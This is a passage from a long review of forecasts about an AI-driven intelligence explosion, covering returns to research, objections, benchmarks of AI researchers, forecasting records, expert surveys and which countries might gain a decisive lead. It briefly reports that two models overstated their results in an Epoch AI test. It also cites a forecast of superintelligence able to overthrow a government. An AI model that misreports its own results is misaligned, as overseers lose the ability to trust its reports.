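A fully automated laboratory would have plenty of labor. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and today's models generate roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current ones. Even the low figure of two million is far more than the few thousand researchers that leading companies employ.

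Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that could hold this workforce back, and limited computing power and data are another. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same proportion. But developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might find ways to predict many more.

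Data may limit what the improved systems are good at. AI can practise coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most other work offers no such practice. Public code is a record of programming itself, but the public record of running a company or negotiating a ceasefire is mostly people's descriptions of it. A data centre full of AI researchers might therefore keep raising its own test scores without getting better at much else. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

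One objection is that AI could develop a much faster way of learning and pick up other skills soon after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. If he is right, AI research itself might still speed up, but a system produced this way would be less likely to be able to run everything else.

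The remaining frictions are hard-to-automate tasks, which limit AI research much as they limit the economy, and processes that take time. A leading company's training run, for example, can last three months or more. Developers may avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how much progress they can make this way.

### How many researchers can work at once

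Standard models assume that adding researchers helps by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then build on the results.

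Adding a second research team may not double discoveries the way adding an identical factory doubles robot production, because both teams might discover the same algorithm. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them, keep them from repeating one another and combine what they find. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". One example is the software Anthropic developed to coordinate teams of AI agents.

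His results depend on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard conclusion holds. If it falls behind them but still improves faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In the standard equation, λ would fall as the workforce grew, so an estimate based on thousands of human researchers would be unreliable for twenty million artificial ones.

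AI researchers have some advantages over human researchers in working together. A new copy needs no training or introduction to the project, and copies can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. Their main disadvantage is that they are so similar. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr. AI researchers are currently much less varied than people, but developers should eventually be able to make them more varied.

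Researchers could measure this limit fairly cheaply. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

### Thorstad's five objections

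Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in a philosophy journal in 2024, makes the most systematic case against the idea. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect them to improve themselves faster and faster until they are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

He first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires extraordinary evidence, and rapid growth in the past isn't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted the growth of world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

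Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so computer chips kept improving only because companies put vastly more money and people into the work. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it.

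The standard model already includes this effect as β, and his own example of chips is less discouraging than it looks. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while an eighteen-fold increase in effort is just over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of one. Part of the effort was spending on equipment, so the return to labour alone would be lower, and better chips also require new factories. But the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without stopping a feedback loop. The drug figures support him better, because spending rose enormously while the number of new drugs did not.

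His third and fourth objections are bottlenecks and physical limits. A single slow component can hold up an entire process, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times the width of an atom. These are strong reasons to think that an explosion would end, but weaker grounds for predicting how far AI would get first. AI that improved a thousandfold and then stopped could still transform the world.

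Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

The choice of scale partly explains this. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra hundred points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. Progress that looks linear in ratings is exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This weakens the chess example but not the weather forecasting one. It also means defenders need to say which measure of intelligence they mean and why a large increase on it would bring great power.

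In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author reply to critics such as Thorstad by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for safety, while the case for it is much stronger and the objections to it are less convincing. Ord's example of a constant tenfold speed-up shows why this is reasonable. Such a speed-up would give people very little time to react but wouldn't require the endless acceleration that Thorstad doubts.

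They also defend the strong version, using evidence on machine learning and their own mathematical model. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, however, a reader noticed that for one field, linear programming, the paper gave returns of 1.51 where the source's more complex statistical method gave about 1.08. One of the paper's authors admitted two errors in the figures but said the source's simpler estimates were preferable. Because the threshold is one, the choice between two reasonable methods can determine whether the result is a rapid explosion or growth that barely speeds up.

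In the same discussion, the author argued that a company hiring real people soon runs out of the best candidates and must hire weaker ones, while copies of one talented engineer, "Ava", stay as good as the original. A reader agreed that a few copies would help but said a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots. Both effects are real, and the balance between them probably changes with the size of the workforce, as Trammell's argument also implies.

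### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI is improving quickly at well-defined research tasks. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents do the later stages of another model's training. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6, released about six months later, scored 23.2%.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a rare open record of who contributed what. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* reports that four recent improvements were tagged as AI-assisted. The record also includes deeper contributions by humans, such as Muon, a new training method that cut training time by 21% in October 2024.

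Designing good experiments is harder, and it matters a great deal if chips are the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compares models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems like those at leading AI companies. The model or expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same AI coding agent does all the programming. A run can use up to 40 hours on a powerful chip. A model that reaches the best expert's score with half as much computing counts as having twice the experimental "taste".

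Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage over the experts could be small. If a score of 2.3 carried over to real research, a company could learn more than twice as much from its existing chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

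Sherburn also looked at how good the final results were and found no change in the trend, with performance still doubling only about every 15 months. This is compatible with the faster trend because, when a problem gets harder towards the end, a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's score much sooner but then get stuck only a little beyond it. For an intelligence explosion, how far researchers get probably matters more than how soon they match the expert, so the slower trend deserves at least as much attention as the faster one.

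In October 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such methods.

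AI models also seem weak at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) showed six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same broad directions as people but did much worse on specific approaches. The test favours human habits, because an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

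*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, discusses the experiment in which Kapoor and Narayanan's expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The agents worked on questions from good papers that were not yet public, so they couldn't look up the answers. The article attributes their failure to a lack of creativity and judgment. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly to see how quickly better training overcomes this, and they warn that other bottlenecks may then appear.

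AI could begin a loop of self-improvement before it is good at inventing methods or deciding what to study, because many small gains add up. But the loop would be more likely to run into diminishing returns if people still had to supply the deeper ideas.

### What the companies report

Company figures show that AI is doing more work, but they don't clearly show that progress is getting faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI found a record number of experiments per active researcher in August 2026. Both the use of its coding agent and the supply of chips had grown, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent contributed.

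In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

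In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. This and the earlier statement could both be true, though it seems like a reversal. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a large share of the work and only keep progress at its old speed. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. Nobody outside the company can tell, because they would need to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

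Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, a figure outsiders had usually overestimated. This supports the idea that software can drive rapid progress, and makes ever-larger training runs a somewhat less likely explanation for the high estimates of returns.

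But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may have to run many expensive experiments to find out how to train a model cheaply. His figures therefore don't show whether research would keep speeding up if the supply of chips stopped growing, as a software-only explosion requires.

### The records that would decide it

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists could then estimate the return to each without having to use the number of published authors as a stand-in for labour. Ord would add to the list the generation times for pretraining and for later rounds of training. If generations are getting shorter, growth can speed up even when each one adds no more than before.

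Companies could also record which tasks AI does without help. Epoch AI's *Toward an ONET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. The time people spend on tasks rated below 5 would be more informative than the number of tasks rated 5. If that time kept shrinking for every task, bottlenecks would be easing. If it became concentrated in a few tasks, such as choosing research directions, those tasks would limit how fast research could go.

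A company could gauge whether computing power was limiting AI progress by counting how many improvements found on small models still worked on its largest one, and by tracking whether reliable answers required larger and larger experiments. Companies already have these results, because they test ideas on small models before paying for a full training run.

The clearest evidence would come from several generations of AI developed with roughly the same staff and number of chips. The returns to research effort would be above one over that range if each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last, and below one if the doublings took longer as AI did more of the work. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips to run this experiment, but one could set aside a fixed share of its chips for a team of AI researchers and track the team's progress on a small model.

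## How far such forecasts can be trusted

AI companies may never publish the records that would show whether their research is speeding up, so most people have to judge the forecasts from outside. They can check how similar claims have turned out, or examine the proposed mechanism and look for signs that it has started working. People tend to be sceptical if they begin with the long history of failed predictions about AI, and to take the forecasts seriously if they begin with recent trends.

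### Where the odds start

Bayes' theorem combines the two approaches. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence, and says that

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose someone gives a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, to the claim that AI will transform the world within a few years. They then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Someone who started at 10% would reach about 53% on the same evidence.

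| Prior | After evidence ten times likelier if the claim is true | After two such pieces, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Two people can agree about every experiment and still disagree about the conclusion because they start with different priors. The philosopher Dan Williams explains in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) that sceptics start with a low prior because crazy things rarely happen, and the predicted transformation would be the largest and fastest in human history. But the same forecast can be described in ways that sound much less crazy. Williams notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. That this trend will last two more years is not an unusual prediction, even if the result would be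 extraordinary.

Much of the dispute over the burden of proof is about which description should set the prior. Thorstad puts the burden on defenders of the singularity hypothesis. That is a fair standard for deciding what to believe but a poor one for deciding what to prepare for, since people insure their houses against risks far smaller than 9%. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments concern how fast and how large the change will be, not its direction, and that none of them is decisive.

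### Predictions that came too early

The optimists' record is bad. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Good's forecast for the twentieth century also failed.

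By 1993 the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge gave a fixed window of 2005 to 2030 partly in response, so that nobody could accuse him of moving the date. He based his confidence on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop he described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

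The catalogue can't supply a base rate, because it collects only failures. Counting failures also doesn't show how far away an event is, because every date predicted for it before it first happens is wrong, whether the event is one year away or a thousand. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. The record is a good reason to distrust the optimists' dates, but a weaker reason to reject what they say will eventually happen.

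### Predictions that came too late

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI's abilities than overestimated them. The best-documented case is a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction), forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

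The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not simply timid about technology. Individual forecasters also did no better than two crude rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Accuracy on these short-run questions was unrelated to forecasters' views of the long-run risks, so someone who predicted the maths medal deserves some trust on AI benchmarks but not necessarily on those risks.

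Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

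Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were among the few who were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Its authors' own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found progress on measurable quantities running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 to 18 months.

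But most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. So far, the record supports both forecasts of rapid gains in ability and forecasts of a slow economic response.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026. In November it concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Several commentators then admitted they had been too cautious. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that it was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming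 for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he moved his forecast to 2030 at the latest.

Part of Patel's reasoning was that mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a machine that only solves problems gives them part of what they want. AI companies mostly care whether a new method works, so he thinks persistence and a talent for connecting known ideas, which have helped AI make so much progress in mathematics, will be even more useful in AI research.

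The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) also shortened his forecast in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, citing Patel's interview with the safety researcher Paul Christiano. These revisions shouldn't count as independent evidence, because people were reacting to the same report and to one another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the people revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, and worries that some are now overcorrecting.

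Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. Many sceptics accept that this may come soon but think AI would then lack the data to master other fields. If they are right, METR would have seen the same acceleration, so its report shouldn't change their view on whether AI could master those fields. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

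### What the surveys ask

The largest current survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round held in April and May 2026. Unusually, panellists estimated the size of the change, placing AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale's top three levels nearly match the rival views.

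| Impact by 2040 comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Farming | 24% | 23% |
| The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave about a 30% chance of a change smaller than the one electricity brought. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters now predicted larger changes than before, and superforecasters had raised their forecasts more. The forecasts were for 2040, so someone who expected a change as large as farming by 2060 would have to give a lower answer.

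The same round asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their desk work, at a reasonable cost. The experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Yet they gave 35% to an impact at least as large as farming's by 2040. They may think AI could have that much effect without matching most professionals, or they may not have checked one answer against the other. (The first set of figures uses medians and the second uses averages, so the comparison is rough.)

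One of the round's forecasts nearly came true while the survey was still open. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. If the figure doubled every seven months, it would reach that level by about March 2027.

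In LEAP's earlier *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened about a year after the forecast.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had the largest number of expert respondents, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the answer had been 2060. But when the 2023 survey asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the answer was 2116, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A machine that beats people at every task could presumably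 do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording.

Wording can mislead the people who run surveys too. LEAP's organisers first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress, then corrected this after a reader complained on the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid. Someone who thought rapid progress impossible could still answer 23% if they expected that share of panellists to call moderate progress rapid. Results also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts' respondents each give only a few dates and probabilities, so analysts have to choose a curve to fit through them and a way to combine the curves.

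Most forecasting questions are still about when AI will be able to do something rather than what would follow. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on what would happen to society if AI research accelerated, but it had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, far too few to settle anything. We would learn more about the scale of the change from a larger version of this survey than from another one about dates.

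### Faith, money and moving targets

Critics have long called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", a religious hope in technical language. Vinge replied light-heartedly in 2010 that one of his scenarios, a world full of tiny networked processors, looked more like animism than apocalypse. He thought religious parallels were bound to appear wherever technology raised deep questions about the mind. The resemblance is real, since his 1993 essay considers immortality and a golden age, but the essay also considers human extinction and doubts that an unchanging mind could live for thousands of years without becoming like "a repeating tape loop". A resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false, but it is a reason to check whether the forecast's supporters respond to evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo did publish a grade showing that their own scenario had predicted faster progress than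 actually occurred.

The charge of commercial interest deserves more weight. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that AI leaders make grand claims partly as marketing. A boast that a company would make whether or not it was true is not evidence. An outside assessment such as METR's is worth more, and so is a claim that goes against its author's interests. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview he gave as a private citizen that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026). Such a forecast could advertise how powerful the products are, but he also wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their secrets safe, which is hard to explain as marketing.

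Some versions of the claim are close to unfalsifiable. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI, so nobody now alive could prove him wrong. Vinge's forecast was easier to test. In 1993 he wrote that if the singularity were not coming, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. A forecast with a date can still be hard to score. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that Anthropic's descriptions leave key parts of the term unclear.

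### Tests with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the case for explosive growth, made rival predictions on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that anyone can soon check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

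| Deadline | What would have to happen | Who expects it | Who doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all mental work | AI Futures Project, 35–65% | Tadepalli |
| End of 2028 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Kokotajlo, over 50% | Erdil, about 20% |
| End of 2030 | AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | LEAP's experts, who imply about 20% for a lower standard by 2039 |
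| 2040 | American growth approaches 10% a year | Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation | Their slower simulation, which reaches only 2.5% by 2075 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than they seem to. Moving from 20% to 50% takes only evidence that is four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong, and a year of results could easily provide it.

The first three tests measure ability, so Kokotajlo could be right about all three while Narayanan and Kapoor were still right that society changes slowly. Comparing those views would require measuring how much society changes after AI first beats the experts. The slow-diffusion view will have passed its hardest test if hospitals, factories and national output look much the same five years later, and failed it if output is growing by 20% a year.

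Christiano's forecast assumes that there won't be a deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did hold AI back, a missed date would be little evidence of what AI could have done. Forecasters would need to say in advance what counts as a slowdown, because otherwise they could blame any miss on one.

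## Which countries would gain, and how long a lead would last

Many American leaders describe AI as a race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a 2024 report in which a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as skilled people at most mental work. Whether such a race makes sense depends on what a lead would be worth and how long it would last.

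### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project gains a decisive lead depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. The leading projects in a technology race are usually a few months to a few years apart. If the transition took decades, several countries would probably complete it at about the same time. If it took days or weeks, the first project might finish before the second had started, and the winner could then dictate to everyone else. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.

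In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could be as decisive militarily as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI progress were very fast.

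His comparison is easy to check with arithmetic. If AI makes military research ten times faster, and one country reaches that point three months before another, the first country's lead is worth 30 months of research at the old pace. The second country speeds up too when it reaches the same point, but it remains three months behind on the calendar, which is still 30 months of research at the old pace.

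Thirty months is a serious gap, but the coalition's lead over Iraq was about ten times as long. If research ran ten times faster, a country would need a head start of two to three years to match that lead. A three-month head start would be enough only if research ran about a hundred times faster, making those months equivalent to 25 years. The leader would also have to build what it had designed. Aschenbrenner replies that the first superintelligent systems might be able to disable a rival's forces by hacking, without waiting for new factories.

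### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also pull ahead through economic growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years, since (1.30 / 1.03)^10 is about 10.3. If the slower country also starts growing at 30% after three years, the leader remains about twice its size.

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson explains how the ratio could keep rising even if both countries had the same technology. If output can buy more AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. He models output after *t* years as

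*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one isolated economy is twice the size of another and starts out growing at 5% a year, so the smaller one starts at 2.5%. The larger economy is three times the other's size after 10 years and eleven times its size after 18.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and the United States might reach it alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would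 take the American share to about 70%.

No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. America would have to reinvent the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML, for example. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the cost, because an economy that doubled every year would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. American companies would have plenty of AI to do the thinking, but they would also need factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI system might therefore teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block its own companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow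 the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay expects secrets to be much easier to keep once AI does the research, because no human employees would know anything worth leaking. That might protect the research, but rivals can still learn from the products, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart.

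### When a head start fades

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the same contest between two economies. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. The follower catches up if the feedback between these gaps is weak, but if it is strong, the leader keeps pulling away even after the head start has gone.

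Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. The ranges in the table cover versions in which investment responds quickly or slowly.

| Length of head start | Runs in which the follower catches up | Runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
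| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common, but it barely changes how often the follower catches up. That depends on whether better AI directly speeds up further AI progress, as in an intelligence explosion. About 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from runs with this feedback.

These percentages depend on the range of strengths Sytsma chose for that direct feedback, so they aren't forecasts. The values were drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes a gap in AI quality add to its own growth. Five-eighths of the runs therefore had something like an intelligence explosion built in. A researcher who thought one unlikely would choose a different range and see far more followers catch up.

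Sytsma's model is more useful for comparing responses. Once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, the follower could restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow the leader's research. A strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. If AI research starts to accelerate itself, a country that waits for clear economic evidence before responding will probably act too late.

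### The limits of perfect planning

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) doubts that superior intelligence would win wars so easily. In 1940 Germany conquered France by drawing its enemies into the Low Countries while its main force attacked through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had recognised this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the main force. A perfect planner might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. Enemies also try to be unpredictable, so even the best strategist sometimes loses.

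Speed has limits in war too. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with radio jamming and simple nets. An army run by AI would still lose equipment constantly, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced the losses. Weisiger accepts that such an army might easily beat a backward opponent, but expects it to have a much smaller advantage over another advanced military. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political success, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

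Ukraine also shows how much power depends on production. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, while a Pentagon plan aimed for 300,000 by 2027. The United States has far better AI companies than Ukraine, but that hasn't given it a comparable drone industry. Ferguson still expects AI to favour large countries eventually, because they can afford both the data centres and the factories.

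Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that discussions of AI-enabled conquest usually leave them out, even though a country without AGI could still destroy an attacker that had it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this defence by locating submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles.

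The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that an attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off networks. The attack would also have to work almost perfectly, because a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would miss at least one about 40% of the time.

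Fearon's argument is convincing for the next few years, because arsenals already exist and even a small chance of retaliation is terrifying. It is weaker over decades. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Defenders would have AI too, but they can't redesign a submarine every few months.

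### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen mainly by using general-purpose technologies widely, even when others led in inventing them. The main rival to his theory is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

The rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914 is one of his test cases. The American advantage was in using machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Government armouries had developed the method for guns, and toolmakers carried it into sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. A standard screw thread, which William Sellers proposed in 1864, helped parts from different workshops fit together. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could apply known methods,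 though few of them did frontier research. Germany was ahead in much of science and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, so a forecaster who looked only at the newest industries might have picked Germany instead.

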